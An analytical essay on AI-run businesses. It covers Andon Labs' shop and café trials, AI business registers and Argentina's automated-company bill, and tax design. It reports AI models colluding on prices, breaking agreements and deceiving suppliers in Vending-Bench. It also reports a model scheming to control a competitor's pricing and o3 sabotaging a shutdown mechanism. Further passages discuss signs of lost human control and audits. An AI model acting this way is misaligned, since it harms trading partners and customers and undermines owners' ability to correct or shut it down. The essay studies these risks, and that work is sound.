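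In August Luna dismissed a worker for the first time, which made headlines, but people were involved at every stage. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, so Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which humans at the company reviewed and carried out. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

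The café in Stockholm opened in mid-April with a budget of $21,000 and an AI agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini. Mona did much of the paperwork well. It arranged electricity and internet service, got a permit for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. By May, however, the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), which drew on an Associated Press story. Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. It bought too much bread on some days and ordered too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs blamed the ordering mistakes on the limit to how much text the model can process at once, because old orders eventually fell outside it.

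*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona, the AI running the café, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, a barista complained that Mona sent messages at all hours of the night, forgot holiday requests and regularly asked staff to pay for supplies themselves. The pay was good, and an Andon Labs employee said the company would have stepped in if it hadn't been.

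Six months later the café was still not making money. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running Mona often cost as much as the café took in that day, or more. Cheaper AI would reduce those losses, but ten sales a day would hardly cover a barista's wages.

These are only two shops, both owned by one company. Neither had a comparable human-run shop to measure it against, and many human owners also lose money in their first year. Luna also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not one of the leading models by the summer. The failures are still informative because a simulation probably wouldn't have revealed them. Both agents handled suppliers and permits reasonably well, but they had trouble remembering what they had already done, understanding a room they could see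 only in photographs, and giving people a reason to come back.

### How AI sellers treat competitors and suppliers

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. In a test that Andon Labs published in July 2026, the competitors were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They emailed each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three were buying drinks for $1.50 each. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed.

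When Sol broke the agreement, customers saved only one cent and still paid 43% more than the drinks had cost, while Sol could take its rivals' sales. Competition authorities often rely on cartels falling apart because each member is tempted to cheat, but cheating by a cent at a time may not lower prices much unless the other members respond.

*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reported that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the other models, and agreed to fix prices while secretly lowering its own. The article connects this conduct to a record balance of $11,182. But Andon Labs' leaderboard gives the same figure for Opus 5's solo runs, so the balance does not show how much Opus 5 earned by breaking agreements.

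An earlier test came closer to one company taking control of another. According to a summary by NeuronFeed, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could control the competitor's prices. A company in that position might keep its name, owners and bank account but have little say over what it charged. In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With samples this small, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collusion.

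The models' behavior has varied without a steady trend. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Opus 4.8 as an improvement on earlier Claude models, which had been deceptive and power-seeking, and Fable 5 as a step back. In September, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 did not collude, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

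The instructions probably encouraged some of this. Models in Vending-Bench have been instructed to do whatever it takes to maximize their balance. According to hugobowne's *Andon Labs*, the prompt for an arena test of Claude Mythos Preview also included a threat to shut down underperforming agents. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may see no reason to be honest with an invented supplier. But a company founder could easily write the same instruction, and investors may put the same pressure on a real AI manager.

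The tests also weaken the hope that A-corps would police one another, because the models in the arena made agreements easily and broke them whenever that was profitable. But Epoch AI lists no courts or regulators among the things a model faces in the simulation, and A-corps would face both. A better test of the A-corp proposal would let a simulated court seize money from sellers that broke contracts, then compare how often sellers cheated with and without the court.

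### Paid freelance work

AI agents have improved much faster at individual jobs than these shops might suggest. The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

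That is a sixteenfold increase in 13 months. It is most relevant to the claim that companies will stop needing workers, at least for work delivered over the internet. A company that sold Fable 5.2's output without checking it would still disappoint clients on more than half its orders, but it might already be viable if it employed one person to reject the failures.

The index measures whether an agent can complete a job that someone else has defined, not whether it can find clients, decide which jobs to take or keep a company solvent for a year. Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on the freelance projects, but GPT-6 Astra topped the September leaderboard for the simulated vending business, where Fable 5.2 later came 12th. Part of that difference may be due to Fable 5.2's suspicions about the test, but the difference is still a reason not to treat a high project score as a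 measure of how well an agent can manage a business.

### Companies that claim to have no employees

A company without employees is not necessarily AI-run. The United States has tens of millions of businesses with no employees, and most of them are people working for themselves. A company can also report no employees because another company employs everyone who works there. At Andon Market, Luna chose the staff, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their wages. Petersson described these businesses as having zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026), but humans do the physical work and reviewed the dismissal.

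Publicity has often been more favorable than the accounts. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared in mid-May, a few days after reports that the café had spent about three times what it had taken in. At the time, 50 to 80 people a day were visiting for the novelty, many more than the number of purchases Tuutti reported in November. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except to market the startup behind it. Andon Labs does, though, show the shop's sales to the exact dollar on screens inside, so visitors can check the claims.

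A test of whether an AI agent can support a company would need outside customers who want the product, and accounts that include rent, the cost of the AI model and the wages of everyone who helps, whoever employs them. No AI-run business described here has made a documented profit from the general public after paying all those costs. Project Vend came closest to a working business, with mostly profitable weeks, but its customers were the developer's staff and its partner stocked the shelves.

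Better evidence may be available soon. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets people hand a company over to AI agents with access to email, telephone and banking. It began as a research preview with a waiting list. If many owners use it and publish their failures as well as their successes, researchers could compare hundreds of AI-run companies with human-run ones in the same trades.

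### Measurements that would show a loss of control

Profits and test scores can't show whether people are still able to redirect a company. Other measurements could, and most of them would be fairly cheap to collect from a company that cooperated:

| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Share of the AI manager's decisions that owners reverse | Owners object to many decisions but reverse few |
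| Time needed to replace the AI manager, measured in a drill | The company cannot operate without its current manager |
| Share of sales made to other AI-run companies | The share rises while less of the output reaches people |
| Share of profit that owners receive | The company withholds money that owners have asked for |
| Share of essential work that only people can do | A strike would no longer stop the company |
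| Share of court orders the company obeys in full | Compliance falls as the company grows |
| Share of a vital service that the company provides | The state cannot close it without serious harm |

A low reversal rate can mean either that the owners agree with the AI manager or that they have stopped checking its decisions. Suppose the manager makes 10,000 decisions a year and the owners reverse 50, or 0.5%. An auditor could choose 200 decisions at random and ask the owners what they would have done with the same information. If they would have changed one, the owners and the manager mostly agree. If they would have changed 16, or 8%, then about 800 of the year's decisions went against the owners' wishes and about 750 of those stood. The auditor should choose the sample after the manager has made the decisions, because advance notice of an inspection may change the model's behavior, and should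 give more weight to decisions involving more money.

Sales between AI-run companies also need careful interpretation, since many of those goods eventually reach a human buyer. An auditor would need a separate count of the machines and buildings that AI-run companies buy to expand their own production. National accounts already separate goods that companies use up in production from goods for final use, but they do not record whether an AI system manages the buyer.

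By most of these standards, people firmly control today's AI-run shops. Anthropic's staff overruled Claudius when they chose to, and a clerk at Andon Market could ignore Luna without consequences. If the store or the café closed, most people in its city would not notice. Both also depend on money from their owner, Andon Labs, which could end either experiment by no longer paying its bills. A profitable company would not need its owners' money, so they would have to rely on their legal right to replace the manager.

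## Tying each firm to a human owner and a public register

To tax an AI-run corporation or refuse it a banking license, officials have to know which company acted and which people own it. Arbel and colleagues use a story set in 2030 to show how both facts could be hard to establish. A homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another developer's model, and works with a group of small, cheap AI agents that examine nearby routers. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the house has been using a defense contractor's network. The small AI agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

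People who owe tax often hide things on purpose, even if nobody in that story did. Suppose a country charges AI-run corporations 30% on annual profit above $100,000. A company with a profit of $5 million would owe $1.47 million, but if its owner split it into 50 companies that each made $100,000, they would owe nothing. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage this, and point out that AT&T has not divided itself into millions of subsidiaries. But if a new company cost $500 to form, 49 of them would cost $24,500, and AI agents could do the extra paperwork cheaply. The tax office can remove the saving by taxing companies with the same owner on their combined profit, but only if it knows who the owner is. A sector ban has the same weakness, since a barred company can enter the industry through a second company that nobody has connected to the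 first.

Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean the link between an AI system's actions and a human being. "Thick" identity means telling AI agents apart by the goals they pursue, so that a penalty falls on the agent that caused the harm. Taxes and sector bans depend mostly on thin identity.

### How the register would work

Anyone who formed an A-corp would have to register it and disclose its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control or profit from it. A change of ownership would take effect only once the public record showed it, as with land. American states require far less of ordinary companies. Delaware and Wyoming, for example, will register an LLC without learning who owns it. Congress created a federal database of beneficial owners to fill the gap, but since March 2025 the Treasury has exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it.

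The register would also hold each company's public key, which anyone can use to check signatures made with the AI manager's private key but not to forge them. If an agent orders 1,000 chairs for an A-corp, the seller's software looks up the company's public key and confirms that the signature is genuine. Web browsers do much the same when they connect to secure sites, and Arbel and colleagues expect the check to take a fraction of a second. The register could also list each agent's permissions, such as spending up to $10,000 before a certain date or trading in one market but not another. An order above the spending limit would then fail.

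Because every signature leaves a record, investigators could trace a purchase to the permission behind it, then to the manager that granted it, and finally to the company and its owner. They would not have to decide whether two copies of a model count as the same agent.

It is less clear who could see the owner's name. Arbel and colleagues want a public register that ties AI actions to known people, but they also compare the credential to a credit card. A shop can see that the card is valid, but the bank keeps the customer's name private unless legally compelled to reveal it. Tax officials would need the owner's name every year, not just after something had gone wrong, while a shop selling chairs to the firm would not need it. There is a good case for publishing the names of large companies' owners, because journalists and rivals can spot false entries that a registry clerk would miss.

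Because signatures are useful only if somebody checks them, businesses and platforms would have a legal duty to verify the credentials of AI agents they deal with, much as know-your-customer rules require banks to confirm who their clients are. A business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused. Unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system, and anyone who presented false credentials would face civil or criminal penalties. Arbel and colleagues also describe a narrower version limited to areas such as finance, health care, critical infrastructure and driving.

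The duty has a large gap because people who buy things for themselves would face no new checks. An unregistered agent could avoid the rules by posing as a person, and an online shoe shop would have little chance of noticing. Banks, landlords and data centers are better placed to detect such an agent, because they have stronger reasons to ask for identity documents and a growing company can hardly do without their services. Strict checks by these suppliers would probably achieve more than light checks by every supplier.

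A valid signature proves only that the signer had the key. A thief who copied the key could empty the company's account with valid signatures. The register therefore needs a fast way to cancel a key, and someone other than the AI manager must have the authority to do so.

### Why registration would have to be compulsory

Many owners would register without being forced to, because suppliers that ship goods before payment want somebody to sue, and a company with a lasting name can build a reputation. Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why voluntary registration would not be enough. Some victims, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, never choose to deal with the company. Some agents will lie about which company they belong to. Some customers and suppliers, including money launderers and buyers of illegal goods, want secrecy themselves. Others have nothing to hide but would rather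 not check, because checks cost money, turn away business, and make it harder to claim ignorance later.

A mandate would help most with the supplier that prefers not to look. It would remove that supplier's excuse and bind its rivals too, so an honest supplier would no longer lose customers to a careless one. It would also help the pedestrian, but the vehicle would need a visible number as well, because an injured person cannot read a digital signature. It would help least against two parties who both want secrecy and can ignore the law together. To reach them, the state has to rely on something they both need. Arbel and colleagues suggest access to compute and to the American market, because an agent that lies about its owner still needs chips to run.

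Taxation is another reason to make registration mandatory. If registration were voluntary and registered companies paid a special tax, companies would have a reason to stay off the register, and those with the largest profits would gain the most by doing so.

### What a human owner can do

Recording an owner's name helps the tax office even if the owner never acts, but it helps keep the company under human control only if the owner can act and sometimes does. The owner's main powers are to replace the AI manager, take profits out as dividends, and wind the company up. With a register of keys, replacing the manager could be as simple as recording a new public key, after which the old manager's signatures would stop working. Dividends slow the growth of the company's assets, and winding the company up gives the owner whatever is left after it has paid its creditors.

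These powers can be weaker than they look. An owner who dismisses an AI manager may find that the only good replacement is another copy of the same model. The manager also keeps the accounts, so an owner without an independent auditor cannot easily dispute a report that there is no cash for a dividend. Owners who live on the company's income may not be able to afford to close it, even when they dislike what it does.

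Passive owners may have no reason to use their powers. Suppose replacing a poor manager would add $10 million to a company's value, but a shareholder would have to do $5,000 worth of work to find this out. A shareholder with 0.01% of the company would gain $1,000 from the change and end up $4,000 worse off. If ten thousand such shareholders owned the entire company, each of them could sensibly leave the manager alone.

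Nominees are people who lend their names to the real owners, usually for a fee. A retired clerk who receives $100 a month to appear as the owner of 300 companies will not use an owner's power to dismiss their managers. Heavy penalties deter nominees who have something to lose, but a court cannot collect a fine of millions from one with no savings. A searchable register makes nominees easier to catch, because one person listed as the owner of 300 companies stands out.

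Chains of companies can hide an owner without anyone lying. Suppose Maria owns 51% of company A, which owns 51% of B, which owns 51% of C, which owns 51% of D. Maria controls D through a majority at every step, but she has a claim to only 0.51⁴, or about 6.8%, of its profit. A register that listed everyone with a stake above 10% would leave her out, so the definition of a beneficial owner has to include control as well as shares. If two companies own each other entirely, tracing their ownership never leads to a person, and the registry should refuse to register them.

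AI-managed funds are harder to deal with, because the register can be accurate while an AI system casts the owners' votes. Suppose two million people put their pensions into a fund, and an AI system chooses the shares and votes them at company meetings. Every company the fund holds has human owners, though the savers may not even know they own it. If one of those companies has an AI manager that refuses to pay dividends, another AI system, perhaps built on the same model, decides whether to dismiss it. More disclosure would not help much, but a legislature could require human trustees to cast the fund's votes on a few matters, such as replacing a manager or closing a company. The trustees would need advice from a source other than the fund's own AI system, or they might approve whatever it recommended.

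### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's Congress has had to consider many of these problems in a bill. On May 29, 2026, President Javier Milei's government proposed replacing the country's 1972 companies law. A summary by the law firm Marval, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, describes a general loosening of the rules, in which AI is only one part. For example, companies could pursue any lawful activity and settle internal disputes by arbitration under foreign law.

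Article 14 of the government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) creates the automated company. A company of any type qualifies if it conducts its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operations. It must declare this in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. If its AI systems harm someone, the company is liable with its own assets.

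Argentina's draft bill requires a company to have at least one owner, although The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reported that the bill would let AI agents own and operate a company with no shareholders. Article 1 defines a company as one or more persons who agree to contribute to a business and share in its profits and losses, and the charter must identify each of them. But those persons can be other companies, and one single-owner company can own another, so the charter need not name a human being.

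Milei defended the bill in the *Financial Times*. Officials presented it, together with low taxes and freedom from AI regulation, as a way to attract technology companies. Milei also compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company. According to The Next Web, the historian Yuval Noah Harari responded that the most important thing the company ever did was burn down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, after which it ruled the region as a private empire. Harari warned that Buenos Aires might become a "new Batavia" and argued that a company with no clearly accountable human behind its decisions leaves the kind of liability gap that company law is meant to prevent.

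The example partly works against Harari, because people ran the Dutch East India Company. But its directors were in the Netherlands, many months by ship from the men who burned Jayakarta, and could do little about a decision already carried out. An owner who learns only afterwards what an AI manager has done is in a similar position. The episode is better evidence about the dangers of distant control than about AI management.

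Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business, sided with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. He also wants developers to resist any illusion that their systems are quasi-persons with rights. He is objecting to rights for AI systems, but Article 14 gives legal standing to a company that uses them. Companies already have that standing, and people don't conclude from it that companies are conscious. The objection would be stronger if people began to treat an automated company's rights as belonging to its software.

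Milei answered on social media that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, since regulators would deal with a named structure instead of hidden software. Arbel and colleagues make much the same argument for the A-corp. The argument is reasonable, but a company's name helps a regulator only if it leads to a responsible person or to enough money.

The draft does keep several human roles, though the most specific ones belong to DAOs, which it makes a separate type of company. A DAO must have at least one human legal representative. If it has to register with the anti-money-laundering authority, one of its representatives must serve as compliance officer. A promoter signs the founding document and has unlimited liability for the obligations of setting up the company. That liability is brief, because the company takes over legitimate obligations from the promoter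 once it is registered. The draft requires the representative to be human but calls the promoter only a "person", so another company could perhaps be the promoter.

Under Article 102, the administrators of an automated company, who are the equivalent of directors, may use AI to make decisions but remain responsible for configuring the system and supervising its results. They are liable only if they were at fault, so if an administrator took proper care and the AI system still caused harm, the victim could normally collect only from the company. An administrator can also be another company.

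The people who proposed the A-corp dismissed Article 14 on the CLS Blue Sky Blog as "A label, not a leash". They argued that without registries, keys or disclosure of beneficial owners, a victim could not find the right company to sue. This is fair about keys, but the draft does provide for registries. Each company would have a free public file, and a national register would combine the local ones. The draft also bans nominees and hidden partners and gives them unlimited liability. DAOs must have a system that links every holding to an identified member at all times, and a DAO whose members remove that system must dissolve. Article 14 puts no such duty on automated companies, so their ultimate owners are easier to hide than a DAO's.

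The registries would also have limited powers. The draft forbids them to restrict or add conditions to what the law allows, so they could not use their own regulations to demand the names of ultimate owners. Local registries would have 15 days to pass new entries to the national one, which is quick enough for an annual tax return but much too slow for a seller who wants to know whether a company canceled an agent's key that morning. Even so, in Senado de Corrientes' *Resolución Nº 14*, a provincial senate defended the provinces' powers against several articles, including those on registration.

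### Would a responsible legal person be enough?

In the legal press, Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) soon identified the most delicate point as how to attribute intent, liability and proof when a business no longer has human operators. According to ANR's *El Senado debate la reforma de sociedades para crear empresas* (2026), a Senate committee was due to begin debating the bill on June 24 with a presentation by its chief sponsor, deregulation minister Federico Sturzenegger. The bill then stalled, but Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reported on August 11 that the ruling bloc had revived it despite the criticism. About a week later, specialists gave the committee conflicting views, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026).

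In El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), published on August 20, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the ruling bloc in the Senate, said that the government, in a concession, now planned to make responsibility for automated companies much firmer, with "responsables físicos", meaning human beings. But El Día also reported that either a human or a legal person would be enough, and that Bullrich wanted the administrative body to include at least one legal person with the competence to control the automated systems. The bill was still in committee, with several more weeks of debate expected before any decision. What happened to it afterwards is unclear.

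The difference between a human and a legal person matters because a legal person can be a company with almost no money, whose only owner is another company. A victim would have a second company to sue and the tax office a second one to pursue, but they might still find no one who could pay or change what the AI system did. The draft's article on companies as administrators ends by excluding DAOs, but that exclusion does not mention automated companies, so one AI-run company could be legally responsible for supervising another unless the new wording prevents it.

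One argument for allowing a legal person is that a specialist firm with engineers, insurance and a reputation might supervise an AI system better than one individual could. The firm would need enough capital to pay for its mistakes, an owner whom officials could trace, and a named employee with the authority to shut the system down. These conditions are needed because adding another company to the chain would not by itself add any human control.

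A rival bill by the deputy Marcela Pagano, published as Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, insists on a human being. Its slogan promises companies in 24 hours, but no ghost companies. The table compares its rules with the government's draft as written before the announced change:

| | Automated company, government draft | DAO, government draft | Automated company, Pagano's bill |
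|---|---|---|---|
| Required human | None under Article 14; administrators may be companies | At least one legal representative | At least one compliance officer living in Argentina |
| Owners on record | Immediate members, who may be companies | The identified holder of each share | People with over 10% of the capital or votes, or with effective control, through any chain of companies |
| Payment for harm | Company's assets, plus administrators if they are at fault | Company's assets, plus the representative in cases such as deliberate harm or abuse of powers | Company's assets, with compulsory insurance for larger or riskier companies |

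Pagano's compliance officer would answer for the lawful operation of the AI system and for the company's obligations to tax authorities, workers and consumers. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, limited liability would lapse for debts that arose during the vacancy. The administrators, and any owners who had tolerated the vacancy, would then have to pay those debts themselves. This gives the owners a strong reason to keep the post filled. Each year, registries could also randomly audit up to 5% of companies under the simplified rules, which might expose some owners who had lied.

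The bill's weakness is that it gives the compliance officer heavy liability but no express power to stop the system. A company could hire someone who needed the salary, ignore their objections and leave them to face the authorities. The officer needs the right to suspend the AI manager's key, and some protection from dismissal for doing so.

### Alternatives to a new kind of legal person

Shruti Rajagopalan, an economist at the Mercatus Center, argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Argentina's draft supports her claim that it is not sufficient, since a company can have full legal standing and still leave a victim or a tax inspector unable to find the person behind it. The A-corp proposal also treats personhood without registration as dangerous.

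They disagree about whether it is necessary. A state could hold the people who deploy AI agents responsible for everything the agents do, which would make a new entity unnecessary. Arbel and colleagues reply that those people may be abroad, dead, bankrupt or unable to foresee the harm. They compare the agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. The law sometimes holds Walmart liable, but nobody would want a system that could punish Walmart but not the employee.

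The comparison supports putting some assets at risk when an AI agent does wrong, but it does not show that the assets must belong to a new type of company. An ordinary LLC can own a bank account and rent compute, and a court can seize both. A legislature could require any company with an AI manager to register its keys and beneficial owners without creating a new type of company. That would work just as well for tax purposes, and founders could not escape the rules by choosing a different form of company.

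Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, has proposed a registration scheme for AI agents. Unlike a register of AI-run companies, a register of agents would cover those working inside human-run firms. But agents would be much harder to count than companies. In the story of the home network, a single request created 17 copies of one model, and some of the other agents existed only as long as the job lasted. A company could give a number to each long-running agent that can spend money, and let short-lived copies act under that agent's number. Tax officials would still need the company register, because agents do not file accounts and their numbers alone would not show who received the profit.

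The objection that AI agents are too unstable for the law to treat as one entity is also mainly about counting. Arbel and colleagues list several reasons to take it seriously. Models from different developers can work as a team. A company can replace an agent's model, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing of the original remains. Two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals, and no one can reliably read a goal from a model's internal workings.

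They explain what is at stake with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty did, and the law has to punish both. A court facing a group of AI agents would have to know which case applied.

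The A-corp is supposed to make this unnecessary, since careful delegation and the failure of careless companies should leave only companies whose agents share the same goals. But the argument works best if the agents that cause a harm still run the company when it pays. A lawsuit can take years, and developers often replace their models well before one would end. If a model caused harm in January, the company replaced it in March, and a court penalized the company in June, the penalty would fall on a manager that had no part in the harm. The new manager might still learn to avoid similar conduct, much as a new chief executive learns from a predecessor's fines. But the old model would have had less reason to care about the penalty if it expected to be replaced first.

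Tests by Palisade Research, cited by Arbel and colleagues, offer some evidence about what models treat as their own survival. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the behavior also depends on the prompt's wording, which makes it a poor basis for predicting how an AI manager would respond to a fine on its company.

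The stability objection is therefore a serious problem for the plan to deter AI agents directly, but a much smaller one for taxes and sector bans. A tax inspector needs to know what the company earned and who owns it, not how many agents run it or whether they are the same ones as last year. If the selection process works as Arbel and colleagues expect, it may also weaken human control, because a company whose agents all share one stable goal is easier for a court to deter but may be harder for its owner to redirect.

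Some American states have taken the opposite approach and denied personhood to AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. In 2024 Utah prohibited government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, plants and several other things. Neither law clearly prevents an A-corp, because the legal person would be the company, not the AI system running it.

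Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go much further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, stop them from owning property, and bar them from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. The bill lapses if the legislature does not pass it before the two-year session ends in December 2026. Banning AI managers at least addresses the right problem, but a company could comply by having a human manager sign whatever an AI system recommended. The company would then look human-run on every public record, and a tax or sector ban on AI-run corporations would not apply to it.

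## Choosing what to tax

Once officials know which companies AI systems run and who owns them, a legislature has to choose a tax base, which is what it will tax. A tax on AI-run corporations could raise money for people who lose their incomes, or it could slow the growth of companies that people may later be unable to control. A base that raises plenty of money may do nothing to slow that growth.

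The company that pays a tax may not bear all of the cost. If it raises its prices, customers bear some of the tax, and if it orders fewer chips, chipmakers bear some. The rest reduces the owners' returns or, in a company without owners, the money the AI manager has to spend.

| Base | Who mainly bears the tax | What it discourages | Effect on the growth of AI-run companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Owners, and partly customers | Investment, unless the company can deduct it at once | Slows growth, but only if reinvested profit is taxable |
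| Retained earnings | Owners who leave profit in the company | Automatic reinvestment | Slows each company, though owners may start others |
| Assets | Owners | Holding assets, especially ones that earn little | Slows growth, but least for the most profitable companies |
| Compute or tokens | Users of AI and their customers | Any use of AI | Slight at low rates, and human-run companies pay too |
| Robots | Companies that automate, and their customers | Replacing workers with machines | Slight at the rates economists have derived |
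| Consumption | Households | Buying things instead of making them at home | None on profit that a company reinvests |
| Land and other fixed factors | Whoever owns them when the tax begins | Almost nothing | Slight |

### Profit, retained earnings and assets

Profit is the obvious first choice because tax offices already know how to tax it. In the earlier example, AI-run companies begin with 1% of all assets, earn 20% a year and reinvest everything. A 30% profit tax would cut their growth to 14% a year, so they would reach half of all assets in about year 45 instead of year 30.

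That calculation assumes that the companies pay tax on the profit they reinvest, but often they don't. Suppose an AI-run company earns $5 million and spends all of it on chips. If the law lets it deduct the whole cost that year, its taxable profit is zero and it grows as fast as it would with no tax. If it has to spread the cost over five years, it can deduct only $1 million in the first year and owes tax on the other $4 million. Economists often favor immediate deduction because the state then bears a share of every investment and takes the same share of the proceeds, so a project worth doing without the tax is still worth doing with it. But immediate deduction also means that the tax doesn't slow the growth of a company that keeps reinvesting all its profit.

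Technology companies can already grow very large while paying little or no tax on profits. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, but received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Ramzanali lists effective tax rates of 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, compared with the standard rate of 21%.

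A tax on retained earnings applies only to the profit a company keeps. A company that earned $10 million and paid it all to its owners would owe nothing under this tax, and it would not grow. The owners might invest their dividends in new AI-run companies, and AI-run companies' combined share of assets could then keep rising. But each round of expansion would need a decision by a person, who might prefer to spend the money on something else. This makes retained earnings the tax base most closely connected to human control. The tax works less well on an ownerless company, which has no one to pay dividends to and would just pay the tax.

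The United States already has a narrow version, a 20% accumulated earnings tax on companies that hold back profit to help their shareholders avoid income tax. A company escapes it by showing that the business reasonably needs the money. Expansion can count as a reasonable need, so an AI-run company that put all its profit into growth might owe very little.

An annual tax on assets reaches companies that report no profit, but it takes the smallest share of gains from the fastest-growing companies, which are the ones it most needs to slow. A 4% tax on everything a company held at the end of the year would take 84% of the gain from a company earning 5%, but only 24% from a company earning 20%. In the example above, the tax would delay the halfway point from year 30 to year 41. An ordinary profit tax takes more from companies with higher returns, so it is better at slowing their growth, provided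 that the law spreads deductions for equipment over its useful life.

### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood work out which tax base would suit an economy where machines can do essentially all valuable work, including physical work. They begin with the standard advice for today's economy, which is to raise most revenue from taxes on wages and broad consumption and to leave the normal return to capital untaxed. The normal return is the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, given its risk. Economists call anything above that a rent, which a government can tax heavily without discouraging investment.

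The objection to taxing the normal return is that the tax compounds. Savings of $100 that earn 5% a year grow to $432 in 30 years. If the government takes 30% of each year's return, they grow to only $281, so the saver loses 35% of what the money could have bought. Someone who spends the $100 today pays none of this tax. The tax therefore encourages people to spend now instead of saving, and the economy builds fewer machines and factories.

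In the first of Korinek and Lockwood's stages, human labor matters much less to production, but people still consume most of what the economy makes. Taxes on wages then fail as a source of revenue. If *w* is labor's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut back their work when taxes rise, the most that a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, is

w / (1 + εw)

With ε at 0.5, a labor tax can raise at most 46% of output when labor earns 60% of income, 18% when it earns 20%, and about 5% when it earns 5%. All American taxes together now raise around 25% of output. If labor's share fell below about 29%, a labor tax alone could not raise that much. This is a serious problem for the federal government, which gets about three-quarters of its revenue from taxes on labor, according to Ramzanali.

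Korinek and Lockwood favor consumption taxes at this stage. A consumption tax with a constant rate takes the same share of people's purchasing power whether it came from wages or wealth, and whether they spend it now or in 30 years. For example, a 25% tax on purchases has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. Either way, someone with $125 before tax can buy $100 worth of goods. Replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%.

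High consumption tax rates would lead people to evade the tax or do more for themselves at home, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Korinek and Lockwood therefore think it may make sense to tax some goods more heavily than others. If a government could not raise consumption taxes far enough, it might also need some tax on the normal return to capital.

A consumption tax raises money without slowing AI-run companies. Under a value-added tax, the most common kind outside the United States, each business charges tax on its sales and reclaims the tax on its purchases, so households bear the cost. The companies in Critch's production web, which trade mainly with one another, would reclaim nearly everything they paid. Their owners would pay the tax when they spent their dividends, but a company that reinvested all its profit would pay no dividends.

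This gap leads to the second stage, in which AI systems produce most of the output and consume a growing share of it. Korinek and Lockwood model an AI entity that owns all the capital. Each year it spends part of its resources on its own goals, pays tax on the remainder, and reinvests what is left. The government cannot tax the AI's spending, and that spending does not benefit people, who live entirely on the tax revenue. The model can also represent a small group of human owners who already have everything they want to buy and let AI systems reinvest the rest.

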